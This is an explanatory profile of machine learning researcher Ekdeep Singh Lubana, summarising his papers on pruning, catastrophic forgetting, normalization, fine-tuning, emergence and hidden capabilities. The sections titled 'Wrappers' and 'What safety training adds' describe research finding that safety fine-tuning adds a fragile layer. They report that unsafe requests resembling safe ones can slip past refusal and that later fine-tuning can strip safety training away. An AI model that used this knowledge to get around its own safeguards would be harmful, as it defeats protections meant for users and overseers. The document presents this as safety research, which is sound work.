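# Ekdeep Singh Lubana: research career from Michigan and Harvard to Goodfire

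## Roorkee and Michigan: from efficient vision systems to the theory of training, 2019–2022

Ekdeep Singh Lubana is a machine learning researcher who studies how training shapes the computations inside a neural network. He earned a degree in electronics and communication engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee in 2019 (the date comes from secondary profiles, not a university record). He then did a PhD at the University of Michigan, which he completed in 2024, according to his Future of Life Institute biography. His advisors were Robert Dick, of Michigan's electrical engineering and computer science department, and Hidenori Tanaka, a physicist at NTT Research. Lubana was also affiliated with Harvard while at Michigan. He went on to a postdoctoral position at Harvard's Center for Brain Science and then joined the interpretability company Goodfire, which his Hugging Face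 profile lists as his affiliation.

ML Anthology's publication list, *Lubana, Ekdeep Singh*, has 49 entries from 2020 to 2025, many of them workshop versions of later papers. The oldest entry describes a camera system. Nearly everything after it concerns training, so a few basic ideas need explaining first.

### How a network learns

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long sequence of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that sequence. One of the small image classifiers that Lubana used at Michigan has about 1.2 million parameters.

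Training starts from random parameters. A program runs examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works out the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope:

θ → θ − ηg

Here θ is the parameter, g its slope and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A parameter at 3.0 with a slope of −1 and a learning rate of 0.1 moves to 3.1. Training repeats this update many thousands of times, usually with a few new examples each time.

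Pretraining is a model's first, large training run. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later run that adapts the model to a particular task or standard of behaviour. Both update the model by the same rule, which has no built-in protection for what the model learned before.

Nobody writes a network's final parameters by hand, and it is hard to tell what the network computes by reading a million numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work this out, often by examining the network's activations, the lists of numbers it produces internally while it processes an input. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's Eric Ho says the company is asking what is actually going on inside a network. Lubana's Michigan papers mostly deal with an earlier stage, training, and how each step changes the parameters.

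### A camera that skips what it has already seen

Small battery-powered cameras spend much of their energy capturing images and sending them to a server for analysis, though most of each frame repeats the last one. *Intelligent Scene Caching to Improve Accuracy for Energy-Constrained Embedded Vision* (Simpson, Lubana and colleagues, 2020), a systems engineering paper, describes a method that samples different parts of the scene at very different rates and keeps a stored picture of the rest, called the scene cache. Object detection was 56% more accurate with the software prototype than with a hardware video encoder using the common H.264 standard, and the prototype used about 4% less energy. The University of Michigan filed a patent application on scene caching in June 2021, listing Lubana as an inventor with Dick, Simpson and others.

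No document records why Lubana moved from cameras to the theory of training, but the next paper links the two subjects. It is about shrinking networks, and it opens with the needs of "intelligent edge systems", devices that run a network locally using little power.

Three papers on training followed between September 2020 and June 2021. They are dated now, because their networks are image classifiers small enough to train by the hundred and several of the techniques they analyse belong to that period. The way of working lasted longer than the techniques did. Lubana and his coauthors would take a technique that worked but lacked a good explanation, write down what it does to a single training step, simplify until the algebra gave a prediction, and then train many small networks to check it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that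 several strands of deep learning theory are now converging on a science of training, representations and performance. Lubana and his coauthors had thanked Daniel Kunin for discussions in the first of the three papers.

### Which parts of a network can go

Pruning means deleting parameters to make a network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. Lubana and Dick worked mainly with whole filters, blocks of parameters that a network slides across an image to pick out one pattern. A pruning program scores each filter and deletes those with the lowest scores. Engineers originally pruned after training, which reduces only the computation needed to run the model. By 2020 several groups were pruning at the start of training or soon after, to reduce the computation needed for training too, using scores designed for trained models. This worked better than there was any obvious reason to expect.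 Chaoqi Wang and colleagues had objected that such scores lacked a justification so early in training, and had proposed a new score, GraSP.

Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework For Analyzing Network Pruning*, sorted the scores into three families:

- Magnitude: the sum of θ² over the filter. Small parameters go.
- Change in loss: |θ·g|, the filter's parameters multiplied by their slopes and added up. This estimates how much the loss would change if the filter vanished.
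- Change in gradient norm: θ·Hg, where H (the Hessian) records how the slopes themselves change as the parameters move. GraSP uses this score to delete parameters whose removal makes the gradient larger, in the hope of faster learning.

The two scores can rank parameters in opposite orders. If one parameter has a value of 2 and a slope of 0.01, and another has a value of 0.1 and a slope of 5, magnitude pruning deletes the second, while loss-based pruning deletes the first because its score is 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the second.

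To relate the families, Lubana and Dick let the learning rate shrink towards zero. Training then becomes a smooth motion, called gradient flow, in which each parameter moves with velocity −g. They followed one quantity along this motion, the sum of squared parameters S:

dS/dt = −2 θ·g

d²S/dt² = 2(‖g‖² + θ·Hg)

So the magnitude score is S itself, the loss score is half the absolute rate at which S changes, and GraSP's score is part of the acceleration of S. This provides a justification, previously missing, for using loss-based pruning early in training. It removes the filters whose size is changing most slowly, so training stays close to the course it would have taken without pruning.

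The relation also applied to a method by Haoran You and colleagues, who pruned filters with small scale parameters, but only after the list of such filters had stopped changing. Multiplying a parameter's size by how much it is changing gives the loss score, so their method in effect pruned filters with low loss scores, though they had not intended this.

For magnitude pruning the argument runs through an inequality. After training for a time T,

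‖θ(T) − θ(0)‖² / T ≤ L(0) − L(T)

where L is the loss. A network whose parameters have travelled far must have cut its loss by at least a matching amount. Since parameters start near zero, distance travelled is almost the same as size; the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.994. Lubana and Dick inferred that large parameters are the ones that did most to reduce the loss, and that a network that keeps them will learn faster. The inequality covers the network as a whole, however, and does not divide the credit among filters. That step needs experiments.

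Lubana and Dick pruned three standard architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They removed between 50% and 75% of the filters in 1, 5 or 25 rounds, with one pass through the data before each round. Magnitude pruning gave higher final accuracy than loss-based pruning in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was the VGG-13 network on CIFAR-100 with a single round, where magnitude pruning reached 67.89% and loss-based pruning 68.61%. Most of the gaps are under one percentage point, so the support is consistent but weak. A new score they built from the analysis, |θ| times |θg|, did better than the plain loss score in all 18 comparisons.

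With 25 rounds of GraSP pruning, the ResNet-56 network's accuracy fell to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, the level of random guessing. Lubana and Dick explained this by analogy with a body coming to rest, whose acceleration must oppose its velocity. Filters with the most negative acceleration score therefore tend to have the most negative θ·g as well, and deleting those raises the loss the most. Once training has begun, many of these filters are in the early layers, and the network does not recover from their removal. Wang and colleagues had suggested softening the outputs with a high "temperature" setting before computing the score, which helped, but accuracy still dropped to 86.23% and 57.55%. Taking the absolute value of the score, to keep the gradient's size steady instead of raising it, gave 91.63% and 68.02%.

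Real training takes finite, noisy steps. An appendix shows that the relations still hold on average for such steps, provided the learning rate is small enough that its square is negligible.

### Why a penalty stops forgetting

A network that learns one task and then trains on another often loses the first, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. A popular remedy adds a penalty for moving parameters that mattered before. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, a paper that appeared at the CoLLAs conference in 2022, examined what the penalty does at each step. The total loss is

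L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ α(θ − p)²

The sum runs over all parameters. L_new is the loss on the new task, p is the parameter's value at the end of the previous task, α is its importance to earlier tasks, and λ sets the overall strength. Existing methods differ mainly in how they compute α. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC), for example, uses a measure of how strongly the network's predictions respond to the parameter.

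Putting this loss into gradient descent and collecting terms gives

θ → (1 − ηλα)θ + (ηλα)p − ηg

The first two terms are a weighted average of the current value and the old one. Suppose the old value was 2.0, the current value is 3.0, the new task's slope is −1, η is 0.1 and λ is 2. For an important parameter with α = 2, the weight on the old value, ηλα, is 0.4, and the new value is 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.7. The parameter moves back towards 2.0 even though the new task pushes it up. With α = 0.05, the weight is 0.01 and the new value is 3.09, close to the 3.1 that ordinary training would give.

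Over many steps, the averaging works like a lower learning rate. Each later step multiplies the effect of an earlier push by 1 − ηλα. After five more steps, about 8% of a push on the important parameter remains, compared with 95% of a push on the unimportant one.

The same formula shows how the method fails. If α is 12, the weight is 2.4 and the "average" overshoots, so the parameter swings more and more widely, from 3.0 to 0.7, then 3.92, then −0.59. Lubana and colleagues found training unstable when as few as 5 to 31 of 1.2 million parameters had a weight above 1. Capping just those parameters made training stable, which is good evidence that they caused the instability. They advised keeping every weight between 0 and 1. For the penalty alone, this limit is cautious, because weights between 1 and 2 cause swings that die away and only weights above 2 cause swings that grow.

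Negative importance is worse, because the multiplier then exceeds 1 and every push grows. The published theory of a method called Synaptic Intelligence permits negative importance scores, but Lubana and colleagues found that its code removes them, a step the original paper omits.

For most of the methods, the penalty also constrains the wrong layers. The largest α in the network limits how large λ can safely be, and these methods give their largest values to the early layers. This leaves the deeper layers nearly free to change, although earlier work by Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues had traced forgetting mainly to them. To test this explanation, Lubana and colleagues tried two deliberately crude alternatives, giving all parameters the same importance or giving each a random one. They also split the update into an ordinary training step followed by an explicit average with the old value. The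 averaging weight compares a parameter's importance for past tasks with its importance for the present one, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

The results below are for pictures of flowers divided into 17 tasks, with one pass through each task's data. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Average forgetting (points) |
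|---|---|---|
| No protection | 37.9 | 13.4 |
| EWC | 41.3 | 10.6 |
| Equal importance for all parameters | 59.5 | 1.19 |
| EWC with explicit averaging | 60.0 | 1.03 |
| Replay of stored old examples (ER-Reservoir) | 68.9 | 3.45 |

Weighting all parameters equally recovers nearly all of the improvement over EWC, which calls into question earlier work's focus on more sophisticated definitions of importance. Flowers is a favourable case, however, because each task allowed only about 43 updates, which made a good λ hard to find. On CIFAR-100, explicit averaging raised EWC's accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.8%. Across more than 2,000 trained models, the paper reports an average gain of 6.2% in accuracy and 4.5% less forgetting. Replay was still more accurate, but it requires storing old data, which privacy rules or limited device memory may rule out.

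### Ten ways to keep the numbers in range

Normalization layers rescale a network's activations, or in some designs its parameters, so that values do not explode or vanish from layer to layer. The best-known, BatchNorm, uses statistics from the whole batch of examples. By 2021 it had many alternatives, but there was no general account of when each would work. In *Beyond BatchNorm* (NeurIPS 2021), Lubana, Dick and Tanaka compared ten normalization layers and found a trade-off between training speed and stability. The trade-off is clearest in GroupNorm, which divides a layer's channels into groups and rescales each separately. In an untrained network, the number of distinct directions among the activations grows at least as fast as the square root of the ratio of width to group size. For a layer 64 channels wide, that square root is 8 with groups of one channel and 1 with a single group of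 64. Small groups therefore keep different images distinguishable, which speeds up learning, but they also amplify the gradient as it passes backward, which can make training unstable. Large groups have the opposite effect. In 20-layer networks on CIFAR-100, accuracy peaked at a moderately large group size, where the two effects balanced. The similarity of activations before training also predicted which layer would learn fastest in a given architecture, although Instance Normalization (groups of one) was excluded because its training was unstable. The theory describes networks only at the start of training, and the tests cover only image classification. Lubana did part of this work as an intern in Tanaka's group at NTT Research's Physics & Informatics Laboratories.

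## What fine-tuning changes in a model: work with Hidenori Tanaka and David Krueger, 2022–2024

Hidenori Tanaka, in whose group Lubana had interned, came to machine learning from physics. His website lists a physics degree from Kyoto University, a Harvard PhD in applied physics and a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford. Since 2020 he has led a group at NTT Research, a Californian company that does basic research for the Japanese telecommunications firm NTT. His group began in the Physics & Informatics Lab there. In 2021 NTT Research reached a joint research agreement with Harvard's Center for Brain Science, and in March 2022 the group moved into the centre, among neuroscientists and psychologists.

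In April 2024, according to NTT Research (2024), the company's foundation funded a Harvard fellowship programme in the "physics of intelligence", with the gift worth over $1.7 million if renewed. Tanaka argued for the field on the grounds that AI systems are easier to test and measure than brains, so experiments on them may reveal mathematical principles that hold for both. A year later, the company turned Tanaka's team into a separate Physics of Artificial Intelligence Group (NTT Research, 2025). Its core members were Tanaka, Maya Okawa and Lubana, who was by then an NTT postdoctoral fellow.

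Tanaka is a coauthor on 31 of the 49 entries in ML Anthology's list of Lubana's publications. The list repeats some workshop papers, and Tanaka is on 13 of the 22 entries that remain when all workshop papers are excluded. It also omits at least two papers they wrote together, *Beyond BatchNorm* and a 2023 NeurIPS paper on image generators. Adding those two would bring the count to 15 of 24.

David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, is on 12 of the 49 entries. He and Lubana proposed studying fine-tuning by asking which mechanisms a model uses to get from input to output. Eric Bigelow, who also worked with the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman, ran the first experiments using this approach with Lubana.

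### The straight line between two models

An image classifier can recognise a ship by its shape or by the water around it. Both mechanisms may give a low loss on the training photographs, but only the one that uses shape will still work on a ship in dry dock. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues asked whether this difference is reflected in the model's parameters.

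Take two trained networks with the same architecture and parameters θ₁ and θ₂. The linear path between them is

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂

with t running from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5, every parameter is the average of its two values. Each point on the path is a complete network with a loss of its own, and there is a barrier if the loss somewhere rises above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends:

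L(θ(t)) > (1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂)

For example, if both ends have a loss of 0.1 and the halfway network has a loss of 2.0, a barrier separates the two ends. Other researchers had already found that simple low-loss paths, straight or gently curved, often join networks trained on the same data, a property they called mode connectivity. Reordering a network's neurons changes its list of parameters without changing what it computes, so Lubana and colleagues also tested the straight path after matching up the neurons of the two networks.

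Lubana and his coauthors defined mechanisms through interventions on the data. An intervention changes only one factor in an image, such as the background. A model is invariant to an intervention if it does not raise the model's loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions from a set the experimenter chooses.

Lubana and colleagues added a 3-by-3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, with its position indicating the class, because ordinary photographs do not come with a list of independent factors. Networks tend to rely on easy cues over hard ones. A ResNet-18 trained with the boxes lost much of its accuracy when they were moved to random positions, while one trained without them was equally accurate with the boxes in class-specific or random positions. A curved path with no barrier joined the two networks, but the straight path between them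 had a barrier even after neuron matching.

Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if a barrier remains on the straight path between two networks after their neurons are matched, the networks must use different mechanisms. For example, averaging two shape-detecting networks with matched neurons should produce a network that also detects shapes, whereas averaging a shape detector and a box detector may produce one that does neither job well. The team showed that the conjecture holds for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and supported it with experiments in other settings. Juneja and colleagues independently found a similar pattern in language tasks.

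The absence of a barrier does not prove that two networks work alike, because networks with different mechanisms can sometimes be connected by a barrier-free line, for instance when the mechanisms are about equally complex. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues had found no barrier between a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. This suggests that fine-tuning preserves the mechanism, but a direct test is needed to establish it.

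Lubana and colleagues ran that test by training networks on images with boxes and then fine-tuning them for 100 passes through images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, no barrier appeared and the networks still followed the boxes, since the new loss did not penalise a response to boxes that were absent from the clean images. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks ignored the boxes, but steps that large also tend to damage the useful features learned in pretraining. The exception at small learning rates was when the boxes had predicted the class perfectly during pretraining. The network had then learned nothing else, so it had to find a new mechanism to classify clean images at all.

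### Pushing a model away from a bad cue

The paper turns this geometry into a training method, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). It adds two terms to the usual loss on clean images:

- The barrier term picks a random point on the line between the current and the original parameters, runs images with boxes through the network at that point, and penalises the gap between its loss and 1. This pushes the new network to a place where a barrier separates it from the old one.
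- The invariance term pulls together the average activations for each class with and without boxes, which steers training towards a network that ignores the boxes in particular.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after pretraining with boxes in 80% of the images and fine-tuning on 2,500 clean ones. In the last column, the box stays and the picture behind it changes, so a network that doesn't use the boxes should score about 10%, the same as guessing.

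| Method | No box (%) | Correct box (%) | Random box (%) | Correct box, random picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 64.4 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 48.0 |
| CBFT | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |

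CBFT lost about one point of accuracy on clean images and removed nearly all of the dependence on boxes. It did less well on CIFAR-100, where the colour and position of the box together indicated the class. In the same 80% condition, its accuracy was 34.6% without a box and 23.0% with a random one, and it still scored 27.9% on random pictures with the correct box. Ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate scored 90.5% on that last test. The method also requires knowing the bad cue and having images both with and without it. NTT Research later described the paper as work on bias in AI, though all the cues in the paper are artificial.

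### Wrappers

The box experiments measured networks' answers. Samyak Jain, Robert Kirk, Lubana and colleagues (2023) looked inside small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to see what fine-tuning had left unchanged. Their paper, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, appeared at ICLR 2024, with Jain, Kirk and Lubana as joint first authors. Lubana set the direction, Jain led the experiments and Krueger was the main senior advisor.

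They first needed a definition of capability that did not depend on a model's final answers. They split each input into a part that identifies the task and a part that holds the data. A model has a capability over a range of inputs if, for every input in that range, a simple linear readout from one of its layers gives the correct result. The definition includes a range because a capability can have limits. For example, a circuit built to add 8-bit numbers cannot add larger ones. Because the readout can come from a middle layer, a model may still have a capability that no longer shows in its output.

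Suppose a model can count the a's in a string, and someone fine-tunes it to count b's, but every training string happens to have exactly two more b's than a's. For a string with 3 a's and 5 b's, the model can get the right answer, 5, by learning to count b's or by still counting a's and adding 2. Adding 2 is a much smaller change, but it gives the wrong answer for a string with 3 a's and 9 b's, 5 instead of 9. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If f is the old capability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), so it still contains f.

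They tested this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a transformer's parameters, so they knew exactly how their model counted a's. They fine-tuned it at a learning rate of 0.01 on strings with a fixed difference between the number of a's and the number of b's. The model then got 98.3% of test strings right when that difference held and 0.2% when it did not. Its attention, which selects the positions a transformer takes information from, still went to the a's and almost never to the b's. When a fifth of the training strings broke the pattern, accuracy on test strings without it rose to 97.0%. At a learning rate of 0.001, the model never learned to count b's properly, reaching only 27.2% accuracy even when the training strings had no fixed difference.

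Compiled models are unusual, so the main experiments used models that had learned to count from data. These had about 3 million parameters and were trained on strings from a formal grammar, a set of rules for building sequences. Jain and colleagues varied the share of counting examples in pretraining that involved counting b's, from 0.1% to 30%. In the fine-tuning strings, b's outnumbered a's by one. Models pretrained on few examples of counting b's learned the shortcut of counting a's and adding one. Those pretrained on more learned to count b's properly, provided that some fine-tuning strings did not follow this pattern.

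Three tests then looked for the old ability to count a's.

Jain and colleagues pruned neurons using the loss-based score from Lubana's earlier work, but kept its sign. They computed the score on the old task and deleted the neurons with the highest values, whose removal should lower the loss the most. In models that had learned the shortcut at a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's, while accuracy on b's fell. Choosing neurons by their effect on the old task favours this result, but deleting a few neurons could not have restored the ability if fine-tuning had erased it.

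To probe the models, they trained a linear classifier to read the number of a's from each layer's activations. In most settings, the classifier did about as well on the fine-tuned model as on the original. The exception was models that had little practice on b's and were fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates.

In the last test, reverse fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues trained the models on the old task again. Models with plenty of practice on b's recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with little practice took about 3,000. A comparison model that had started out counting b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and managed it only at the higher learning rate. The slower group therefore needed only about a third less training than the comparison model, which is much weaker evidence that the old capability had survived than the fast recoveries are. The researchers also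 tried to destroy the capability by training models to give wrong answers on the old task, but these models still recovered faster than the comparison models.

Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.1, however, destroyed the compiled counter, and gentle retraining did not restore it. Jain and colleagues limited their claim to fine-tuning on a smaller dataset than in pretraining and at a much lower learning rate, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000. They warned that, under those conditions, if safety training adds only a wrapper, a developer who later fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose could accidentally remove it.

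### What safety training adds

Jain studied safety training directly during an internship with the Oxford team of Five AI, again with Lubana as a coauthor. For *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper, Jain, Lubana and colleagues built an artificial language in which each instruction combines a task with an object. Designing a bicycle is harmless but designing a bomb is not, so a model has to consider the task and the object together. They trained small models to follow instructions, then used three common safety methods to teach them to refuse the unsafe combinations.

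To see how the models distinguished safe from unsafe inputs, the researchers computed the average activation for each kind in every layer. They then took each input's distance from the unsafe average and subtracted its distance from the safe one, so a positive result means the input is nearer the safe average. Safety training split the inputs into two clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers, and stronger methods moved the clusters further apart.

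A small change in the weights produced the split. Safety training changed a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW. The added ΔW responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, and its output lay in directions that W barely used. Unsafe inputs therefore gained an extra component that led to a refusal, while safe inputs passed through almost as before. Similar clusters appeared in the safety-trained versions of the language models Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on a set of 500 safe and unsafe instructions.

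This arrangement is fragile because refusal depends on an input triggering that small change. The model keeps its capabilities from pretraining, so it gives an ordinary answer to an unsafe request whose activations resemble those of safe requests. Jain and colleagues concluded that developers need to rethink how they make models safe. In the same year, Lubana, Krueger and Bigelow co-wrote *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 42-author survey that ML Anthology lists under the journal TMLR.

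### From small models to large ones

Findings from a 3-million-parameter model that counts letters may not hold for models thousands of times larger. Jain, Kirk and colleagues partly accepted this. They described synthetic tasks as a source of concrete hypotheses to test elsewhere, and did not claim that these tasks explained why large models succeed.

Their own more realistic test used 91-million-parameter models trained on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with labels for features such as a plot twist. Kirk fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, then trained them on stories with twists again. In the cleanest comparison, the fine-tuning data paired requests for a twist with stories that had none. This cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never been trained on twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the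 share was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, against 31% for the control. After 300 steps, it was 69% or 81%, against 44%. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps. Two other procedures give weaker evidence, because their models still wrote twists in 31% to 69% of stories before retraining.

Evidence from larger models mostly fits the wrapper account when the fine-tuning is brief. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples raised a model's reasoning to the level of o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, and infers that the ability was already in the pretrained weights. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews studies in which fine-tuning mainly shifts words that carry style, and the final layers contribute most to following instructions. In the small models, too, wrappers tended to sit in the later layers. Much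 of this evidence is indirect, since quick learning shows that a behaviour was easy to acquire but not what changed inside the model. *TuCo* (2025) cites the wrapper result and offers a more direct way to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to each response of a model with billions of parameters.

It is harder to tell what fine-tuning changes in a model's reasoning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that pretrained models were already close to the best fine-tuned ones on tests of knowledge, but far behind on difficult mathematics and on following instructions. Fine-tuning might close such a gap by bringing out a hidden skill or by teaching a new one, and test scores alone cannot show which. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), the name of the training method cannot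 show this either. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, may only make existing behaviour more likely. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for distinguishing the two and treats the question as open.

Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2026) is the best recent support for using small synthetic tasks. In 64 training runs with models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, the results largely matched predictions from synthetic tests on models below 100 million parameters. Those predictions were about which architectures work better, so the match supports the method but does not confirm that wrappers exist. Allen-Zhu also argues that a skill missing after pretraining can be hard to add later, so developers should put reasoning examples into the pretraining data early. This is close to the view of Jain,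 Kirk and colleagues. Their experiments did not include reinforcement learning, however, so they do not show that the wrapper account applies to it.

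## Emergent abilities and in-context learning: the Harvard postdoc, 2023–2025

After his PhD, Lubana became a research fellow in the CBS-NTT Program in Physics of Intelligence at Harvard's Center for Brain Science. Hidenori Tanaka's group there is called Science of AI for Alignment, according to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, also supported Lubana. Its *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page lists him in the 2024 class of the Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety, which now pays $80,000 a year plus $10,000 for research expenses. Tanaka and Krueger were to advise him jointly. No document gives the fellowship's start or end date. Two of his 2024 papers credit the NTT programme with supporting him at Harvard, so the fellowship was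 probably not his only funding. His Bluesky profile, under the name Ekdeep Singh (2025), still listed the Harvard post around August 2025.

The Future of Life Institute biography describes his PhD as a study of points where AI risk regulation can fail: capabilities that appear suddenly, vague inputs that hinder risk assessment, and later fixes that leave a model's vulnerabilities in place. This description fits the second half of the PhD better than the first. The fine-tuning papers deal with later fixes, and the opening lines of a 2024 paper on sudden capabilities cite regulation as a motive. The papers on pruning, forgetting and normalization were not written for that purpose. For the fellowship, the biography lists better ways to evaluate open-ended models, interpretability as a way to monitor risk, and ways to predict what AI agents will be able to do.

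### Several skills at once

Researchers usually call an ability emergent if a model shows no sign of it at small scale and then gains it abruptly as data, parameters or computing power grow, even though the overall loss barely changes. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) proposed that abilities can emerge this way simply because some tasks need several skills at once. Okawa was a colleague in Tanaka's group, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS.

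The team trained a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, on 5,000 pictures of simple objects. Each object had one of two shapes, two colours and two sizes, and the training set covered four of the eight possible combinations. Small blue triangles were the hardest of the missing four because they differed from every training combination in at least two properties. The model got rough shapes and sizes right by the fourth pass through the data, but its objects were mostly red, the majority colour, until about the tenth. It could make the nearer missing combinations in blue by around the 20th pass, and its ability to make small blue triangles appeared suddenly at around the 40th.

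A picture of a small blue triangle is right only if its size, color and shape are all right, so the score is the product of the three probabilities, which hides early progress on each one. If a task needs four skills and each works half the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. If each skill improves to 0.9, the task's success rate rises more than tenfold, to 0.66, even though the rate for each skill has not quite doubled.

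Okawa and colleagues turned this into a small model of learning. If a network has a chance p of picking up each of n skills at any step, the chance that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and four skills, P is 0.18 after 10 steps and 0.84 after 30. The formula assumes the skills are independent and the network never forgets one. The second assumption failed in one of the paper's experiments, where fine-tuning on missing combinations overwrote concepts the model already had. The predicted order of learning held only partly on photographs of celebrities. Like Jain, Kirk and colleagues, Okawa and colleagues offered their small models only as a source of hypotheses, and compared them to laboratory mice.

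### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A model may also have an ability before its outputs show it. Lubana studied this with Core Francisco Park, a Harvard physicist and frequent coauthor of his in these years. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. Early in training, the models produced something close to a circle they had seen, with either the right colour and the wrong size or the right size and the wrong colour. Which error came first depended on the pictures, because models learned colour sooner when the contrast between red and blue was stronger.

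The researchers saved copies of the models throughout training and tried three ways of getting each copy to produce a small blue circle. The first was the ordinary prompt. The second added or subtracted the components for particular concepts, such as blue, in the model's activations. The third exaggerated the prompt, for instance by changing the requested colour's RGB values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). With the ordinary prompt, some of the five runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and the others never did. With either of the other methods, all five succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

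The interventions also failed before that point in training, then began to work at about the same step in every run, which suggests that they weren't producing the result simply by pushing the picture towards blue. The team also took the module that processes prompts from a fully trained model and put it into earlier copies. Ordinary prompts then worked from about the same point as the interventions. So the model first learns to vary colour and size separately, and later learns to connect the prompt to that ability. The 2026 papers on fine-tuning leave open whether it creates abilities or draws them out, but in this small system the two stages happen at different points in training.

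According to the paper's contributions note, Lubana came up with the idea that the ability arrives at this earlier point and framed the work around competence and performance, the terms cognitive scientists use to distinguish having an ability from using it. For example, someone who speaks two languages may use only one of them all day.

Vague training prompts widened the gap between what a model could do and what ordinary prompts elicited. Park and colleagues removed the word for red from some training prompts for red triangles. As they did this more often, requests for a blue triangle increasingly produced a purple one, and eventually a red one. With half of those prompts masked, exaggerated prompts reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary ones still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. A model trained on celebrity photographs never produced women in hats on request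 in 2 million steps, though interventions could elicit them. An assessor who relied on plain prompts would have recorded the ability as absent, which is the kind of regulatory failure the biography refers to. Such interventions, however, require knowing which concept to look for.

### A threshold from physics

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kyogo Kawaguchi and colleagues tried to predict when an ability will emerge. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025. Kawaguchi is a physicist at the Japanese institute RIKEN and the University of Tokyo.

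They began with a stricter definition of emergence. An ability is emergent if performance on a task that needs it rises sharply, several tasks improve together, and the model learns at that point some structure in the data that the ability depends on. The standard example in physics is freezing, in which water molecules lock into a crystal and many of the water's properties change at once.

To test this, they built an artificial language with a grammar and with rules about which words belong together. For example, a man could be tall or walk, but a telephone could not. The language had 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall", split evenly into ten classes. Each entity was compatible with a random 15% of the properties in its class. A small transformer learned to write sentences freely, unscramble sentences and build sentences around given words.

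The model learned grammar first, within about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, it went from almost never to almost always choosing a verb that suited its subject and object, and the loss on all three tasks dropped. Matching descriptions to entities took much longer. Accuracy stayed slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes until roughly 10,000 steps, then climbed to between 30% and 35%. Remembering the pairs it had seen could have raised accuracy to 20% at most, so the model must have been inferring pairs it had not seen.

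A graph shows how it might do so. Draw a dot for every entity and every property, and a line between any two that have appeared together. If "man" is linked to "tall" and "walk", and "lawyer" is linked to "tall", a path runs from "lawyer" to "walk", and the model can infer that lawyers walk. With few lines, the dots form many small islands. Past a certain density, a large share of the dots belong to a single connected cluster. Physicists call this transition percolation. For random links between E entities and K properties, it occurs when the probability of a link reaches

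p = 1/√(EK)

which means about √(EK) links in all. With 400 entities and 100 properties there are 40,000 possible links, and the large cluster begins to form at about 200 of them. At that density, an average entity has half a property and an average property has two entities. Two steps through the graph therefore lead to 0.5 × 2 = 1 further entity on average. With fewer links, such chains die out, and with more, they keep growing.

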